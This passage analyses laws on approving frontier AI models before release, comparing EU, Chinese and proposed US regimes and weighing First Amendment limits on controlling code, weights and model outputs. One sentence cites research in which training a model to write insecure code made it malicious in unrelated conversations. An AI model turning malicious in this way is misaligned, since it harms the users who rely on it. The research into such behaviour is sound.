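The Commission can investigate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could therefore owe €300 million, which gives it a much stronger incentive to test carefully than California's $1 million fine does.

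The same Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling them. It defines these systems mostly by their use, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Providers usually do the assessment themselves, though some biometric systems and products such as medical devices need an outside body's approval. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

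A hiring tool will therefore have to pass a formal check before anyone can sell it, while a model that can write exploits for a web browser will not. The difference makes some sense, because an assessor can check a hiring tool against a known purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. But it means Europe's formal check doesn't cover the releases most likely to be irreversible.

### What China requires

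China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and generally wait for it to accept the filing before they open a service to the public, so in practice filing works much like seeking approval.

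China's tests mostly check the content of a service's answers. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90% of a service's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. A model that is very good at breaking into corporate networks could still pass.

The measures also apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't clearly cover a company that only uploads model weights. This may be why Z.ai could decide for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3.

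| | EU, systemic-risk models | EU, high-risk systems | China, public services | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or ones the Commission designates | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Generative AI services that could influence public opinion | Frontier models, with most duties on large developers |
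| Duty before release | Notify, test and reduce risks | Complete a conformity assessment | Complete a security assessment and file it | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Who judges | The developer | Usually the provider; sometimes an outside body | The internet regulator | The developer |
| Ground for refusal | None before release | The system doesn't meet the Act's requirements | Mostly unacceptable content | None |
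| Time limit for review | No review to wait for | None for self-assessment | None in the measures | No review to wait for |
| If the regulator is silent | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead after self-assessment | The service usually waits | Release goes ahead |
| Appeal | EU courts, against later orders and fines | Against an outside body's refusal | None in the measures themselves | State courts, if the state seeks a penalty |

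### Earlier attempts in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Developers of advanced systems would have had to take part in an Energy Department testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill set no standard for passing the tests, so a bad result wouldn't have stopped a release. The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress data for later rules.

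Within 360 days, the department would have had to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis by MIRI, a research group worried about human extinction, notes that the options for dealing with superintelligence even included nationalization. This approach resembles the advice to learn which tests work before requiring approval, though a year may not be long enough to learn that.

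In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. The Institute for Law & AI said Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

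In July, the pair followed with the FRONTIER Act, which kept the June draft's core, including outside audits and incident reports, and added a narrower override of state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a new emergency power to suspend a model.

### How the July FRONTIER text defined danger

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, proposed a definition of acceptable risk. A developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

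This is close to the calculation in the worked example, but it leaves out the value of waiting. The model in that example would have passed, even though waiting for a perfect test was the better choice. A better standard would also account for whether delaying release briefly, or offering hosted access first, would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

The text defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. The June draft had no "single incident" requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, although the state laws have one. The requirement works poorly for open weights. If 1,000 criminals used a model in separate attacks that each did $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold.

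The definition also addressed marginal risk by excluding information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could cite a library book, but not an earlier chatbot, to show that its model's answers added nothing. This avoids the problem of small risks adding up from one model to the next. But for help with weapons, another clause counted only assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer might argue that an open model had already made such assistance public.

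Two other choices in the text would matter in practice:

- **Publishing weights counted as a substantial change to a model.** A developer that had offered hosted access couldn't rely on its old risk assessment when it published the weights.
- **The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.** If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, such as by distilling larger ones, Congress would have to change the law.

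Only "very large" developers would face assessments by a licensed outside verifier. To qualify, a company needed more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. A startup that had spent $15 billion on training but had little revenue would not have been assessed.

Verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, which auditors that depend on their clients' goodwill may lack.

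### The three bills of December 2026

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The main improvement would be to give the practice a basis in statute, which the June order to Anthropic arguably lacked.

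The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the Secretary of Commerce block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process in their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

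Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three. It relies on outside verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could block dangerous models. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, hasn't formally signed on to the revised bill.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty before release | Get approval | Undergo testing and meet federal standards | Undergo outside verification |
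| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer, unless the model fails the standards or the Secretary blocks it | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| Who bears the burden | The developer | The developer on the standards; the government for a block | Mostly the government |
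| If the regulator is silent | The model waits | Depends on whether a finished test is a condition of release | Release goes ahead |
| Status in early December | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Revised without its Republican co-lead |

The three bills' defaults are predictions based on their general design, and a single clause could reverse them. For example, if MONITOR treated an application as approved after 60 days without a response, it would become a screening law. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology criticized a similar proposal that would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The SAFE draft could instead create a backlog like the EPA's if developers can't use a model until evaluators finish.

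Hashim and colleagues report no deadline for a decision and no special appeal procedure in any of the three bills. If the final texts also lack these, a developer could still use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or lacked support in the record, or to order a decision that the agency had unreasonably delayed. That is more than Anthropic had under export law. But courts often take months to decide such cases, and by then an open model may have caught up. A statutory deadline would protect developers much better than a right to sue over delay.

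None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas a Senate draft in September would have, as Stan reports. The change is good for safety because an override would replace existing state duties with federal ones that might take years to start, but it means companies would have to follow several sets of rules. Representative Scott Peters supported the July FRONTIER bill partly to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

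Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but only in an emergency.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Schiff introduced MONITOR about a month before the current Congress ends in early January, when any bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

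### One open-weight model under three regimes

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights worldwide. The model is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and well ahead of any open model. As released, it would refuse most dangerous requests. Suppose also that MONITOR and SAFE have both become law and survived any free-speech challenge.

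**The EU AI Act would not formally block the release.** The company would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. If it tested only the version that refuses requests, the Commission could later decide that it had broken the law. But the company could publish the weights whenever it chose. The likely fine might still deter it and persuade it to offer hosted access instead. A company that expected to gain more than the fine, or that thought the risk was acceptable, would publish anyway.

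**MONITOR would at least delay the model.** An independent organization would test it, and the company could then release it only with the regulator's approval. The result would depend on the standard for approval, since the same evidence could support either decision. If the regulator only compared total benefits with total risks, it might approve a model that helped defenders enough to outweigh the damage from attackers. The law should explicitly allow the regulator to approve hosted access and still refuse publication.

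**SAFE could stop the model earlier.** The government would first test the model before the company's own staff used it, which might reveal the hacking ability while there was still time to improve security against theft. The Secretary could then block publication. This would help only if the federal standards required evaluators to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

Most of SAFE's duties wouldn't start until 18 months after it became law. Until then, the Secretary would have only the emergency power, which the sponsors describe as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A plan to publish a model's weights immediately might qualify. But the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger, and the act wouldn't yet require the tests that could reveal it. If the company had skipped voluntary testing by CAISI, the Secretary probably wouldn't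 stop the release.

| | Before the company's own staff use the model | Before the weights go online | After the weights go online |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission; no hold | Tests and safeguards; no hold | Fines or a recall order |
| MONITOR | No reported check | Hold until approval | Too late to recover copies |
| SAFE, first 18 months | Passes without an emergency order | Passes without an emergency order | Too late to recover copies |
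| SAFE, after 18 months | Government test and possible block | Second test and possible block | Civil penalties and liability, but no recovery of copies |

If a Chinese company published an equivalent model first, the Commission could try to fine it, but holding back the American model would achieve little. MONITOR and SAFE could therefore require the regulator to review every hold whenever CAISI finds an open model of similar ability, and to lift the hold unless the held model would still add a substantial risk.

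## Does free-speech law allow approval before release?

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. A law that restricts an ordinary product needs only a rational basis, but a law that stops people from publishing something needs an exceptionally good reason. An approval law for AI could face either standard, because courts have barely begun to decide whether any part of a model counts as speech.

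### Source code

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, Americans needed an export license to put encryption software on the internet. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, held for a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit that source code, the text that programmers write, can be expression, because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Snuffle was missing a part it needed to encrypt anything, and Bernstein had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd.

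The government argued that it could control source code because code can run a computer. The panel replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this ability should not let the government license speech.

*Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, order by Chief Judge Hug, 1999). The government then loosened the rules before the rehearing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

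Other appeals courts have reached different conclusions about code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which Chief Judge Martin compared to a musical score that only musicians can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate with each other through code, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

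The most recent decision is less favorable to publishers. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code". Anyone who claims its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the code's form, purpose and use, what it conveys, and who is communicating with whom. The publisher lost because its complaint left out most of these facts.

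In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates must show any further sign of expressiveness to qualify for First Amendment protection. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition. If the justices take the case, their answer could matter more for AI weights than any of the older rulings.

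### Weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train a model, but not the weights. Engineers write training algorithms in languages such as Python and read and argue about one another's code, but they don't discuss a model's weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to a program's machine-readable object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

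The comparison describes weights fairly, but it is weak as an argument from precedent. The *Bernstein* panel expressly took no position on object code, because Snuffle didn't include any. The *Corley* court, by contrast, treated object code as speech when programmers share it with each other.

Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer's best evidence would probably come from research. Scientists download weights to study how models work, and they publish altered versions to demonstrate their findings. That evidence would be strong for a release aimed at researchers but weaker for a file that most people download for free coding help or as a hacking tool.

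A developer could also argue that a model, unlike a gun file, produces language. Even things that express nothing can receive some protection if people need them in order to speak. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax that singled out the paper and ink newspapers used. A control on weights might therefore raise a free-speech problem even if the weights aren't speech.

### Answers

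The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI model's outputs aren't protected speech, because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through them. The model has no rights, its developer doesn't know what it will write, and its user is asking a question rather than making a statement.

Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, focuses on the listener's interests. Mark and Scher cite his point that the First Amendment covers the words of foreign propagandists and dead people because living Americans benefit from reading them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

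Barthold (2026) relies heavily on such cases in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Barthold anticipates the objection that people may read only what remains after the government has regulated the source, and answers it with a 1959 case. The Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book he might not have read, because booksellers who feared prosecution would stock fewer books of every kind. Barthold also argues that choosing training data and setting a model's limits are editorial decisions, like a newspaper editor's.

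Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI text as the speech of the person who used the model to produce it, but not to give the model rights of its own. They doubt that having a listener is enough to make something speech, since a falling tree doesn't speak just because somebody hears it.

The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, saying the company hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Barthold calls the judge's reasoning legally wrong and unworkable.

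Volokh and Barthold have the better argument about ordinary answers. A person who asks a model to explain a tax bill wants to learn something, and it would be strange if the government could freely decide what the explanation may contain. Their argument is much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network. The agent's commands go to computers rather than readers, and Krause notes that states may ban the distribution of ransomware even though ransomware is code.

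### When the government stops a publication

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government suppressed and can't judge whether the suppression was justified.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that Minnesota had used to close a newspaper for attacking local officials. The Court said the government could still block publication in rare cases, such as to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

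The government tried to use this exception in 1971, when *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Officials described the dangers of particular documents to the judges, mostly behind closed doors. In *United States of America v. the Washington Post Company* (1971), the D.C. Circuit found that this evidence didn't meet the standard suggested in *Near*. The Supreme Court also sided with the newspapers, by six votes to three. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, wrote that for a court to block publication, it had to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Although this was a concurring opinion, later courts have treated it as the test.

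The government won once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered a magazine not to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". The judge accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He also made what is essentially the irreversibility argument. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously restrict free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights.

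The injunction lasted about six months. Another newspaper then published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the judge had been right.

### Why irreparable harm isn't enough

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but Stewart's test also requires the harm to be direct and immediate. A newspaper that prints a troopship's sailing date gives the enemy nearly everything it needs to attack the ship. The harm from published weights is less direct, because a criminal still has to download the model, choose a victim and carry out the attack.

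The government would have trouble proving all three elements of the test for either of the two main dangers. A pandemic would do irreparable harm, but a novice would need months to start one. A cyberattack could follow publication within hours, though engineers can repair some of the damage.

Stewart's "surely" also requires much more certainty than the worked example or *Ethyl* would. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak that kills a million people is ample reason for a legislature to act. But a model that created such a risk would probably do no harm, so a judge who took Stewart literally would have to allow publication. The *Progressive* judge didn't take him literally, and another judge facing a similar danger might not either.

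Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research as secret would face this test, but a law requiring approval for models would not. They call an approval rule an administrative prior restraint, which courts may allow if the procedure is fair. Their distinction makes sense if officials test a model's abilities and most models pass. A permanent refusal to let a developer publish something expressive would look much more like the order in *Near*.

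### Rules about what a model does

Courts apply a more forgiving test, intermediate scrutiny, when a law affects speech but isn't aimed at its message. The law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it can't restrict much more speech than it has to. In the leading case, a man burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards, whatever they thought of the war.

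The government also needs evidence. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit quoted the rule that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural" and the restriction must actually reduce them. An agency could probably meet that standard for a model that writes exploits better than any available one, but it would struggle to justify blocking a model that was no better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny to uphold the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted that the government had a strong interest, unrelated to speech, in keeping Americans' data from China. Barthold thinks the decision has already aged badly. It still shows that a national security law can survive a First Amendment challenge even when it threatens a service that 170 million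 Americans use to communicate.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that depends on what the speech is about. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages. A rule that models must refuse to discuss how viruses spread depends on subject in this way, while a rule against releasing models that can break into a test network is mainly about function. Mark and Scher expect an approval law to contain both kinds of rule, because many biological tests consist of questions and written answers.

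Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching international law to designated terrorist organizations, because such help could free up resources for violence. Mark and Scher compare that teaching to publishing a model that terrorists could use. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to known terrorist groups, and the Court said it wasn't approving limits on independent speech, which is closer to what a developer does when it publishes weights for everyone.

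Critics could also object that safety rules change what models say about other subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and other research on political slant in models. If a regulator made a developer retrain a model to get approval, the retraining might alter its political answers too. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that forcing a developer to change its model can be compelled speech, citing *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. A regulator could reduce this problem by stating what a model must not be able to do and letting the developer choose the method.

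Even a duty to publish information can raise a free-speech claim, because the government is making a company speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe California as an early test case.

### What a licensing law must contain

A licensing law for speech needs procedural safeguards. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. As Fletcher summarizes it, the Supreme Court required three things:

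- the restraint may last only for a brief, specified period
- a court must be able to review the decision quickly
- the censor must go to court to suppress the film, and must prove its case there

Judges disagree about whether the last requirement applies to every license. In a 1990 case about adult businesses, three justices thought the government needn't start the lawsuit if the applicant had good reason to sue. A frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason.

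Officials also can't have unlimited discretion. The encryption rules let them refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, a standard the *Bernstein* panel considered hardly any limit. The rules had a 90-day deadline, but officials could avoid it by referring an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

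Courts have accepted fairly short delays. In 1971, the Supreme Court upheld a law on seizing obscene imports by interpreting it to require that the government go to court within 14 days and that the court decide within another 60. A total of 74 days would be a long but tolerable delay in releasing a frontier model.

A licensing law that has nothing to do with content needs fewer procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court required clear standards and effective court review for permits for large events in parks, but not the full *Freedman* procedure. Similarly, a city can require a newspaper to get a building permit. The *Bernstein* panel refused to treat the encryption rules like a building code because the rules applied directly to a form of expression and gave officials regular control over it.

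### Speech claims against the June order

Like the old encryption rules, the June 2026 order against Anthropic required an export license without setting a clear standard or a firm deadline. The EFF, a digital rights group that took part in the encryption cases, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. It also conceded that the cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited regulation.

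According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion, the customer that sued, argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency-powers statute exempts. That exemption reflects free-speech values, so if Legion hadn't dropped the case, a judge could have accepted the argument without deciding whether the Constitution protects AI.

If Fable's answers were speech, the order would probably have failed the *Freedman* test. The government's best defense would have been that the order restricted a hacking tool and covered only foreigners. The *Bernstein* panel rejected an argument about exports similar to the second point, because Americans have a right to speak to foreign audiences.

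Anthropic made a simpler speech claim in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, arguing that the government had punished it for its public statements on AI safety. A retaliation claim like this doesn't depend on whether a model is speech, since the company's statements clearly are. Under any approval law, it would be illegal for a regulator to reject a model because its developer had criticized the President. The developer would still have to prove the motive, which would be much easier if the law required the regulator to give written reasons.

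### How three rules would fare

These are predictions, and they assume that Congress has passed a clear statute and that the agency has good evidence.

| Rule | Speech it restricts | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before hosted access | Answers that people want to read | Licensing safeguards, with intermediate or strict scrutiny | Survives if the review is short and tests dangerous abilities; otherwise doubtful |
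| Ban on publishing the weights of models with proven dangerous abilities | Mainly researchers' use of the weights | Rational basis or intermediate scrutiny | Probably survives if no equivalent model is available |
| Ban on publishing AI research | Papers and source code | The Pentagon Papers test | Almost always fails |

Hosted access involves speech most clearly, because millions of people would be waiting to read the model's answers, while the argument for treating weights as speech is the weakest. The constitutional argument therefore supports the same policy as the safety argument, with light controls on hosted access and stricter ones on weights. Hosted access also helps the government defend delaying the release of weights, because users can still get the model's answers.

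A ban on publishing model weights would be harder to defend if it covered every large model. A university might want to publish the weights of a model that is useless for hacking and biology, to let other scientists examine it. The computing power used to train the model wouldn't be enough to show why the government needed to stop publication.

A research ban would apply to the kind of expression the *Bernstein* panel most wanted to protect. The panel had no doubt that requiring mathematicians to get a license to publish equations would be a prior restraint. The government could classify its own research or attach conditions to research funding. For private research, the main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. *The Progressive* is the only case in which a court has directly considered whether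 such secrecy violates the First Amendment.

### MONITOR and SAFE

MONITOR is vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it has no reported deadline for the agency's decision and no special appeal. If a court treated hosted models as speech, it would probably object to a license that an agency could withhold by not answering. Having independent organizations run the tests would help somewhat, because officials couldn't so easily invent a danger to block a company they disliked.

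Congress could fix most of this by requiring the regulator to approve hosted access within, say, 30 days or ask a judge for more time. MONITOR could keep its stricter default for weights, where the government can argue that it is controlling a tool.

SAFE is in a stronger position because its federal standards would tell developers in advance what a model must pass, and the government would have to justify blocking one. Testing before a company's own staff use the model is especially easy to defend, since the public isn't yet waiting to read anything. But the power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous could give the Secretary too much discretion. A court would be more willing to accept that power if the statute listed the dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons, and barred the Secretary from considering a model's opinions.

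Supporters of such a law can say that testers find out whether a model can break into a computer by measuring what it does, as safety inspectors do with a machine, and don't need to read its answers. The developer remains free to publish its ideas, papers and training code. Since *Corley*, courts have upheld restrictions on software because of its function. Supporters can also argue that a hacking tool should not gain constitutional protection because it can also write poetry.

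Opponents can answer that people increasingly use AI to learn about the world, and that a government able to delay every new model could pressure developers without censoring anything. The Cato Institute considers retaliation especially likely for a product that creates expressive content. A developer waiting for approval might make its model more favorable to the administration in power, and nobody outside the company would know. Deadlines and appeals wouldn't help that model's users, because they protect only developers willing to challenge the government.

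The opponents' argument is strong against requiring approval for every hosted model, but much weaker against temporarily holding back the weights of a model with a proven dangerous ability, particularly while the public can use the hosted version. Congress should put the two controls in separate sections and state that each can stand alone. A court that struck down the first would then not need to strike down the second.
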